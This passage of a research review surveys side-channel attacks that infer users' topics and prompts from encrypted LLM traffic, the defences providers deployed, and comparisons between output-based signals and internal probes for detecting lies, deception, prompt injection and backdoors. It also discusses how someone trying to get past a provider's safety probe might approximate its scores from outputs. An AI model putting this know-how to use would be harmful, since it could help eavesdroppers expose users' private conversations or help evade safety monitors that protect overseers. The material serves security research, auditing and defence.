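*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) examines packet sizes instead. It considers a medical chatbot that answers a known set of 50 questions, and an eavesdropper who has already recorded the packet sizes for each one. The paper tests four ways of drafting tokens, at a low and a high temperature. Random guessing would identify the question 2% of the time.

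| Method | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Higher temperatures make answers vary more, so a recording made in advance is less likely to match. REST was an exception because its patterns were so distinct that the variation hardly mattered.

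The researchers ran the EAGLE test over the internet, with a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Congestion changes packets' arrival times but not their sizes. Packet sizes identified 77.6% of the questions, while arrival times identified at most 14.4%, and only 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server.

Accuracy also fell when users rephrased the questions the eavesdropper had recorded, to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. These rates are well above chance, but the eavesdropper would still usually name the wrong question.

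Speculative decoding also undermines padding every token to the same length as a fix for the earlier leak, because a packet with three accepted tokens is still larger than a packet with one. Wei and colleagues could still identify more than half of the questions after such padding.

### Detecting a rare topic

Someone monitoring a whole network may only want to know which users are discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this kind of monitoring on 28 commercial models. They chose the legality of money laundering as the target subject and asked about it in 100 wordings. They mixed these requests with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

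A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% in these tests because roughly half the conversations were about the topic.

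The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, 82% to 84% on three Gemini models and 71% on the least affected, Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes carried most of the information. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave an AUPRC of 100%, compared with at most 64% for timing alone.

A classifier with a high AUPRC can still raise mostly false alarms when the topic is rare. Suppose it flags half of the conversations about money laundering and 1% of all others. In a balanced test, 98% of its alarms are correct. If only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, it raises about 200 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 0.5%.

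McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision for 10,000 ordinary conversations per target. For the same 17 models, they projected 100% precision at up to 20% recall. At this ratio, GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a projected precision of about 1% even at 5% recall, although its AUPRC was 90%.

The 100% figure is uncertain. Even if none of the 11,716 ordinary questions caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.6 in 10,000 (the 95% upper confidence limit), which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading their results conservatively, since real traffic may differ from their test. The unrelated questions covered all kinds of subjects, so it's unclear how often the classifier would mistake a question on a closely related topic, such as tax evasion, for one about money laundering.

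An eavesdropper could do better with more data. On GPT-4o, the attack's accuracy kept rising as the researchers collected more training data, and several suspicious conversations from one user would be stronger evidence than one.

### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

A provider can pad packets with extra bytes, group several tokens into each packet, or inject dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. They collected real traffic with and without random padding, and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic.

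| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding obscures the sizes of individual packets but doesn't change their timing. It also partly averages out over a long reply, as random noise in scores does over repeated requests. McDonald and Bar Or still judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Their example of GPT-4o on Azure supports this, because when a topic is rare, almost every alarm can be false even at an AUPRC of 90%.

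Grouping worked much better on most of the other models in the simulation, where five tokens per packet removed most of the risk. It seemed less effective in services that already grouped tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still reached an AUPRC of 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 at a time, and the classifiers reached 84%.

Dummy packets don't slow the text, but their effect varied by model. Timing-based scores fell by about 3 to 8 points on six of eight models and barely changed on the other two. The size-based score dropped from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini but was still 93.8% for GPT-4o mini.

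More complete protection requires sending more data. Wei and colleagues padded every packet's text to 1,024 bytes, after which their eavesdropper did no better than guessing, but the padding increased the text data 230-fold. That figure excludes the metadata that services send with each token. With 150 bytes of metadata per packet, roughly what Carlini and Nasr observed per token for Claude, packets would grow only about eightfold.

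Random padding of up to 48 bytes added less data, increasing the text data five- to ninefold. It brought accuracy close to chance for LADE and BiLD, but REST's questions could still be identified about 30% of the time. Grouping the output of 20 checks reduced accuracy from 65% to 9% for LADE and from 100% to 52% for REST.

Padding can't hide timing, so Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a fixed rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. Sending one message every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Sending one every 10 milliseconds would almost eliminate the delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. Combining a fixed rate with packets of equal size would leave an observer little to measure except the length of the reply.

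### What providers deployed

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, added random padding after Weiss and colleagues reported their findings. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, for models on Azure, in October. OpenAI and Microsoft padded each streamed piece with an extra field of random length. Some providers declined to make changes, and others never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of network messages rather than for security.

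A provider's fix may not protect people who use its model through another company's product. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which both grouped and padded their output. A medical chatbot built on a provider's API may receive protected packets, but popular software for building such chatbots sends the text to the user one token at a time, without padding.

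The researchers attacked the other six arrangements. They assumed that the eavesdropper could use the same application and had already collected thousands of conversations from it, covering ten medical and ten legal topics. A classifier using the sizes and grouping of the packets identified the topic in 92% of medical conversations with a GPT-based chatbot, and in 73% of those that went directly through GPT-4o's API. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

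NETECHO then tries to reconstruct both the user's prompt and the answer. It searches the eavesdropper's collection for conversations with similar packet patterns and uses language models to write new text that fits the observed lengths. It succeeded in about 95% of cases, where the researchers counted at least 50% similarity as success.

That criterion is a weak test for the medical conversations because they all followed a similar format. Before any reconstruction, the closest examples in the collection already had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the real answers and 0.94 to the real prompts. Character-level similarity is more informative. It rose from 0.32 to 0.85 for answers from the GPT-based medical chatbot, so the packet sizes contributed substantially, but it reached only 0.47 for GPT-4o's API.

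These results don't measure how well OpenAI's padding works, because the researchers took some of their packet patterns from the plain text of API replies and did not attack the fully padded chatbots.

Newer work confirms that unprotected traffic still leaks information. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy across six types. They ran all the models on their own server, so the experiment did not test any commercial provider's fix. McDonald and Bar Or's measurement of padding on Azure is still the closest to such a test.

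### What accepted drafts disclose about the model

Whether the server accepts a drafted token depends on the large model's probabilities, and therefore on that model's final hidden state for the input. Wen and colleagues show that the company running the model can use this to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that a secret trigger activates. When the trigger appears, the large model departs from its normal behaviour but a clean small model doesn't, so the server usually rejects more drafted tokens. The acceptance rate separated triggered requests from ordinary ones in three families of open models, with almost no overhead.

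The acceptance rate is the signal in streamed traffic that comes closest to showing the large model's confidence, but it measures how closely the large and small models agree. If both models assign equal probability to ten numbers, the large model is very uncertain, yet the server accepts every draft. If the large model is 99% sure of an answer to which the small model gives 5%, the server accepts at most 6% of drafts. When text arrives quickly, the large model is often confident, because both models can predict easy text well, but slow text doesn't show that the large model is unsure.

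Wen and colleagues could log every acceptance and rejection, while an outsider has to infer them from how tokens arrive. This works on only some services. Using only the number of tokens in each group, Zhang and colleagues identified 73% of medical topics from DeepSeek's API but only 11% from GPT-4o's, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o's API sent nearly all its tokens in pairs, whatever the text.

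A single acceptance can reveal a specific fact under the right conditions. In tests on open models, Carlini and Nasr found yes-or-no questions about a secret number in the prompt that the large model usually answered correctly and the small model did not. The delay before the second token then revealed the large model's answer with up to 99% reliability. This helps only an attacker who can add text to someone else's prompt but can't see the reply, because a customer could read the answer directly.

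Accepted drafts can also expose private data that a provider uses for drafting. REST looks up likely continuations in a store of existing text, so an accepted run of tokens must be in that store. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences from one store in three hours, acting as an ordinary user who could see how the tokens were grouped. They recommend that providers draft only from public text.

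Most of the fixes don't affect a customer who is testing their own prompts against a safeguard. Padding hides token lengths from an eavesdropper, but the customer's own computer decrypts the reply and can still time each piece. Only grouping tokens or sending them at a fixed rate would hide the timing from the customer too. But the timing may reveal little about how close a request came to triggering a safeguard. Refusals often use stock phrases that a small model can predict easily, so two refusals could arrive at almost the same pace even if a probe would score the requests very differently.

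## How output-based signals compare with probes inside the model

Outsiders can't run probes on a closed model, so they can't check how closely any of these leaked signals matches a probe's results. On an open model, researchers can build one classifier from the model's outputs and another from its hidden states, using the same inputs, and compare how well each predicts a labelled property, such as whether an answer is correct. The results vary widely by property. Some output-based classifiers beat probes, while others barely improve on guessing on properties that a probe predicts well.

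### Asking the model more questions

The strongest output-based signals come from asking the model further questions after it has answered, then looking for a pattern in its replies. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this method to detect lies. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement, resetting the conversation after each one. Some were about lying, some asked for facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some had no right answer, such as being asked to pick randomly between yes and no. A linear classifier then turned the answers into a score, as a probe does with a hidden state.

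The classifier was trained on true and false answers from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to be honest or to lie. On topics absent from the training data, its AUROC was above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without retraining, it reached 0.88 on Alpaca-7B and 0.80 on Vicuna-7B. It reached 0.76 on role-playing scenarios that gave GPT-3.5 a reason to lie but didn't instruct it to, such as selling a breed of dog with health problems. It did worse than guessing, at 0.42, when a model went along with a user's mistaken suggestion.

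Most of these results improved when the classifier used the difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no" instead of the answer itself. The table gives AUROCs for two types of question.

| Test | Questions about lying, answers only | Questions about lying, with logprobs | Ambiguous questions, answers only | Ambiguous questions, with logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
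| Role-playing scenarios | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with the user's suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Other models told to lie | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A lie can shift the probability of "yes" without changing the answer, and detecting that shift from a single reply requires the logprobs.

These experiments did not include a probe. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) compared output-based signals with probes for a different property, whether the model's answer to a question was correct. They asked the model about 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it could explain its answer, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. They added the model's stated confidence before and after it saw its own answer and, where the task had a fixed set of answers, the probability of each. They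 then compared linear classifiers trained on these numbers with linear classifiers trained on the hidden state at the last token. The table gives AUROCs for two sizes of Llama 3.

| Task | Hidden state, 8B | Follow-up questions, 8B | Hidden state, 70B | Follow-up questions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
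| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Common sense (CS QA) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spotting hate speech (DHate) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

With the 3B model included, the follow-up questions did better in 12 of the 21 comparisons. They did much better on the first two tasks, where the model writes its answer freely, and much worse on hate speech. On that task, a classifier using the 70B model's hidden state identified exactly when the model's verdict was wrong, but the follow-up answers predicted this much less accurately.

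Outputs can outperform the hidden-state classifier without containing more information than the hidden states. By the log-ratio theorem, the relative probability of "yes" and "no" depends only on the final hidden state at the point where the model answers, so a probe at that point could reproduce it. The classifier read a single position, while the follow-up questions drew on about 50 separate computations, each with a new question placed after the model's answer. A single question about confidence, placed after the answer, scored 0.85 on Natural Questions with the 8B model, against 0.65 for the hidden state. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from asking a useful question after the model has answered. A fairer comparison would use a probe that reads the hidden states during the follow-up questions.

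Sam and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but could not compare the follow-up questions with probes on these models. The questions did much worse here, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the first two tasks. On Natural Questions, they did slightly worse than a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. They were better at detecting a hidden instruction to put bugs into code. The follow-up answers distinguished copies given this instruction from normal ones with 99% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o mini, compared with 95% and 88% for a classifier on the top five logprobs.

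A provider that stops returning logprobs makes this method slower but doesn't prevent it. A customer can ask each question k times and count how often the answer is "yes". If the true probability is 0.5, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Sam and colleagues prove that with n labelled examples, the error in the classifier's weights shrinks in proportion to

1/√n + √n/k

so k has to grow faster than √n. When they replaced GPT-3.5's real probabilities with simulated samples, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. The cost is the number of requests. Fifty questions with 100 samples each come to 5,000 requests for every input, although five to ten questions were enough to reach about 0.90 on SQuAD with the 8B model.

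### Where hidden states do better

Other properties show up only weakly in a model's probabilities. A sentence can be likely but ungrammatical, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states separate grammar from likelihood. They damaged sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens, then trained a linear probe to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. They compared the probe with the average logprob per token, a standard output-based measure.

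On three English test sets, the probe distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the average logprob did. The English-trained probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, its AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for the average logprob. The average logprob was better at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones. It also did well on pairs of nearly identical sentences, probably because comparing them cancels out the effect of rare words. On Dutch pairs, it identified the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the probe.

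The hidden states also contained much of the information in the logprobs. A linear readout of the last hidden state explained 51% to 68% of the variation in average logprob across six models, and adding the logprob to the probe's inputs didn't consistently improve it. But a single average is a weaker baseline than 50 follow-up answers, so the result doesn't rule out a better output-based test of grammar.

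Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, found a wider gap when they studied reliance on memory. Companies often give a model a document and expect it to answer from that document. If the document was also in the training data, the model may be repeating what it memorised, and the text can look the same either way. The researchers had nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models continue Wikipedia passages, once with the passage supplied and once without it. They then measured the difference at three levels of access:

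- Black-box features compared the meaning of the two continuations.
- Grey-box features compared the two sets of next-token probabilities.
- White-box features measured how far the hidden states moved at several layers.

The output-based (black-box and grey-box) features together had a mean AUROC of 0.579 at distinguishing passages likely to be in the training data from newer ones. The white-box features alone reached 0.833, and adding the output-based features raised this only to 0.836.

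These figures measure whether a passage was in the training data, which Yu and colleagues stress is only a proxy for whether the model relied on memory. A model can be given a passage it was trained on and still answer from the supplied text. The passages in the training data also all dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the hidden states may partly have revealed how recent the subject was. Matching the topics of the two groups changed the scores by at most 0.06 but did not remove the difference in dates. On another collection, the method did no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to differences in where the texts came from.

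In tests of prompt injection, the outputs came much closer to the probe. Dong and colleagues, whose probes detected planted instructions with AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, also asked each model about its situation. They put a question with two options at the start of the model's private reasoning and measured the probability of each option. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, they asked twice with the order reversed and averaged the results:

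s = ½ × (P(A) in the original order + P(B) in the reversed order)

Of the 96 statements tested related to prompt injection, the best one for each model had an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947 for seven of the eight models, without using the probe. The highest score came from asking Qwen3-8B whether a tool's output contained a directive about how the model should respond. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the best statement reached 0.753, while the probe reached 0.979.

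The scores for the outputs are slightly inflated, because the best of 96 statements will score well partly by luck. Customers of a closed model also usually can't insert text into its private reasoning. Still, the results show that a model's answers can reveal most of what a probe detects if someone asks the right question.

### Where black-box methods match or beat internal tools

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then used various tools to try to guess the secret.

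When the auditor questioned the models directly, black-box tools worked best. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools, which translated hidden states into words or recognisable features, did better than reading the model's reply alone but worse than the black-box tools. No method worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English.

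The white-box tools were at a disadvantage in this test because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the hidden states at all during a refusal. The same tools helped the auditor considerably on ordinary requests, where the models had to use what they knew. The tools were also general-purpose, rather than probes trained on labelled examples of each secret. Unrealistic training can instead favour white-box tools. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the secret-word model without any unrelated conversations, and its secret was far too easy to read from its hidden states.

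Comparisons on deception have also been close. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, says in *All Science Papers* that its best probes detected deception by Llama about as well as GPT-4o did from reading the transcript, although the researchers had spent more time refining the probes. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the published study, reports that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat.

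The research group EleutherAI was surprised by how well text-only monitors did in a competition to detect lying models. One such monitor had almost reached the maximum score on one of two validation sets before the competition had properly begun. A small model could judge much larger ones, partly by using its own knowledge to estimate what they knew. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario, but outside their training data they could respond to irrelevant signals.

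*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed. It cites studies in which probes did at least as well as black-box monitors at predicting whether a response would be safe and at spotting models that lie in reply to dangerous requests, and one in which white-box methods gave an automated auditor no extra help. The paper's own probes were highly effective in a setting where earlier ones had failed, so a probe may fail because of how researchers trained it rather than because the hidden states lack the information.

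A company can use output-based signals and probes together. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, proposes judging a probe by how much adding it improves a black-box monitor. By that standard, a probe can be useful even if it is worse than the monitor on its own, as long as it makes different mistakes. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that Parrack and colleagues confirmed serious weaknesses in one common type of deception probe, including a tendency to respond to features that merely accompanied deception in the training data.

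Monitors that read only transcripts need no leak from the API, so their success doesn't show that a model's internal state has escaped.

### Why the gap varies

Every output comes from the final hidden state, and a signal from earlier layers may have faded by then. Wang and colleagues' grammar probes generally did best in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues found the clearest signal at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral 7B but at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a 48-layer Qwen model, the signal peaked at layers 6 and 21 and fell below chance at layer 27. They used only 50 passages for each of these measurements, so the exact positions are uncertain.

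Whether a property shows up in the output also depends on whether it affects the next token. Grammar usually influences an ordinary continuation less than meaning does, which may explain why probabilities track plausibility better than grammaticality. A follow-up question can draw out information in a way the original probabilities can't, because the property then determines whether the next token should be "yes" or "no". In Sam and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 70B, a classifier given the logits for the entire vocabulary scored within 0.01 of the hidden-state classifier on six of seven tasks. Only the follow-up questions did much better on the free-form tasks.

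Training a model to conceal something weakens the most direct signals first. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied, it never admitted to lying, but its answers to ambiguous questions still revealed the lie in many tests. Concealment can also weaken internal signals if the model refuses without using the hidden information. A model's failure to mention something isn't always deliberate. Dong and colleagues found that probes could detect prompt injection in the base versions of two models, before assistant training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The finished assistants often failed to mention the risk in their reasoning, or mentioned it and followed the planted instruction anyway.

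A hidden state has thousands of numbers and a list of follow-up answers has about 50, so a classifier trained on hidden states can more easily fit accidental patterns when there are few labelled examples. Using follow-up answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues needed only 30 examples to reach an AUROC above 0.9 on the kind of lies they had trained on. Follow-up answers also transfer better to new tasks. When Sam and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, the follow-up classifier scored 0.90 and the hidden-state classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing. A follow-up classifier trained on the 3B model also scored 0.84 on the 8B model. A probe can't move between those models directly, because their hidden states differ in length.

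This transfer could help someone outside the company, who could label examples on an open model and try the classifier on a closed one. It is uncertain whether this would work on a current commercial model, because scores were much lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

### Predicting a property and matching a probe

These tests all measure how well a signal predicts a property. Someone trying to get past a safeguard would instead want a signal that rises and falls with the score of the company's probe on each input. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because two equally accurate classifiers can rank the same two dangerous requests differently.

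Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when two scores put all inputs in the same order and is close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.47 between the grammar probe's score and the average logprob, depending on the model and the test set. The logprob therefore gave only a rough idea of the probe's score.

Dong and colleagues' results allow a stricter test, because their best output-based signal was almost as accurate as the probe. They rated each statement by combining its rank correlation with the probe, ρ, and its AUROC, A:

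rating = √(ρ × (2A − 1))

For Qwen3-8B, the statement about a directive in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.947 and a rating of 0.613, so the correlation must have been 0.613² / 0.894, or about 0.42.

Some of that correlation comes simply from both scores being accurate, since both tend to be higher when an injection is present. Suppose that a share π of the inputs contain an injection, and that the two scores agree about nothing else. With AUROCs of A₁ and A₂, their expected correlation is

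ρ = 12 × π(1 − π) × (A₁ − ½) × (A₂ − ½)

The probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of about 0.975. If 20% to 25% of inputs contain an injection, as in the held-out data for another model, the formula gives 0.41 to 0.48, and the observed value of 0.42 is within this range. On these figures, the model's answers and its probe largely agreed on which inputs contained an injection, but there is no sign that they ranked inputs similarly within each group.

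Comparing refused prompts requires that ranking, so an output-based signal with a high AUROC could be nearly useless for it. The estimate comes from one statement and one model, and a classifier fitted to many answers might match the probe's scores more closely. Researchers could test this by training such a classifier to predict the probe's score instead of the property.

None of these studies has measured how well output-based signals agree with probes on a commercial closed model. Sam and colleagues had only the outputs of the GPT models, and the studies that had both signals used open models. Google and Anthropic have built probes for their own models, so they could make the comparison or give an outside researcher the access to do it.

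### What auditors and attackers need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs to assess its risks. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its decision.

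Access to hidden states would give an auditor evidence beyond the model's outputs. The paper's example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor could also test whether any classifier can tell from the hidden states if the user is conservative or liberal. If none can, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This evidence would still depend on trying the right classifiers and layers.

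*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits, though it agrees that some contexts may require stronger access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in use. A probe might find a dangerous tendency that never affects an answer. The secret-keeping experiments also show that a well-chosen black-box test can beat general-purpose white-box tools, though only for small models with secrets the researchers had planted.

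An attacker has an easier task than an auditor, because the attacker needs only one input that works, while the auditor wants evidence that a whole class of failures is absent. Black-box access can therefore be enough for an attack but too little for a rigorous audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, to which they had full access.

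The argument also implies that partial leaks help attackers. The paper describes many black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones, because they need large numbers of outputs to estimate what an insider could calculate directly. The attacks by Labunets and colleagues used Gemini's training losses for this kind of estimate.

The paper proposes giving auditors more access than the public through restricted interfaces that would let them run white-box tests on the company's servers without copying the weights. These interfaces would need careful design, because some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

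Black-box access doesn't let an auditor or an attacker study a system's components separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter or probe running alongside it. Follow-up questions test only the model, which doesn't receive the probe's score and so can't report it. If the filter or probe stops the conversation, there may be no answer to ask about.
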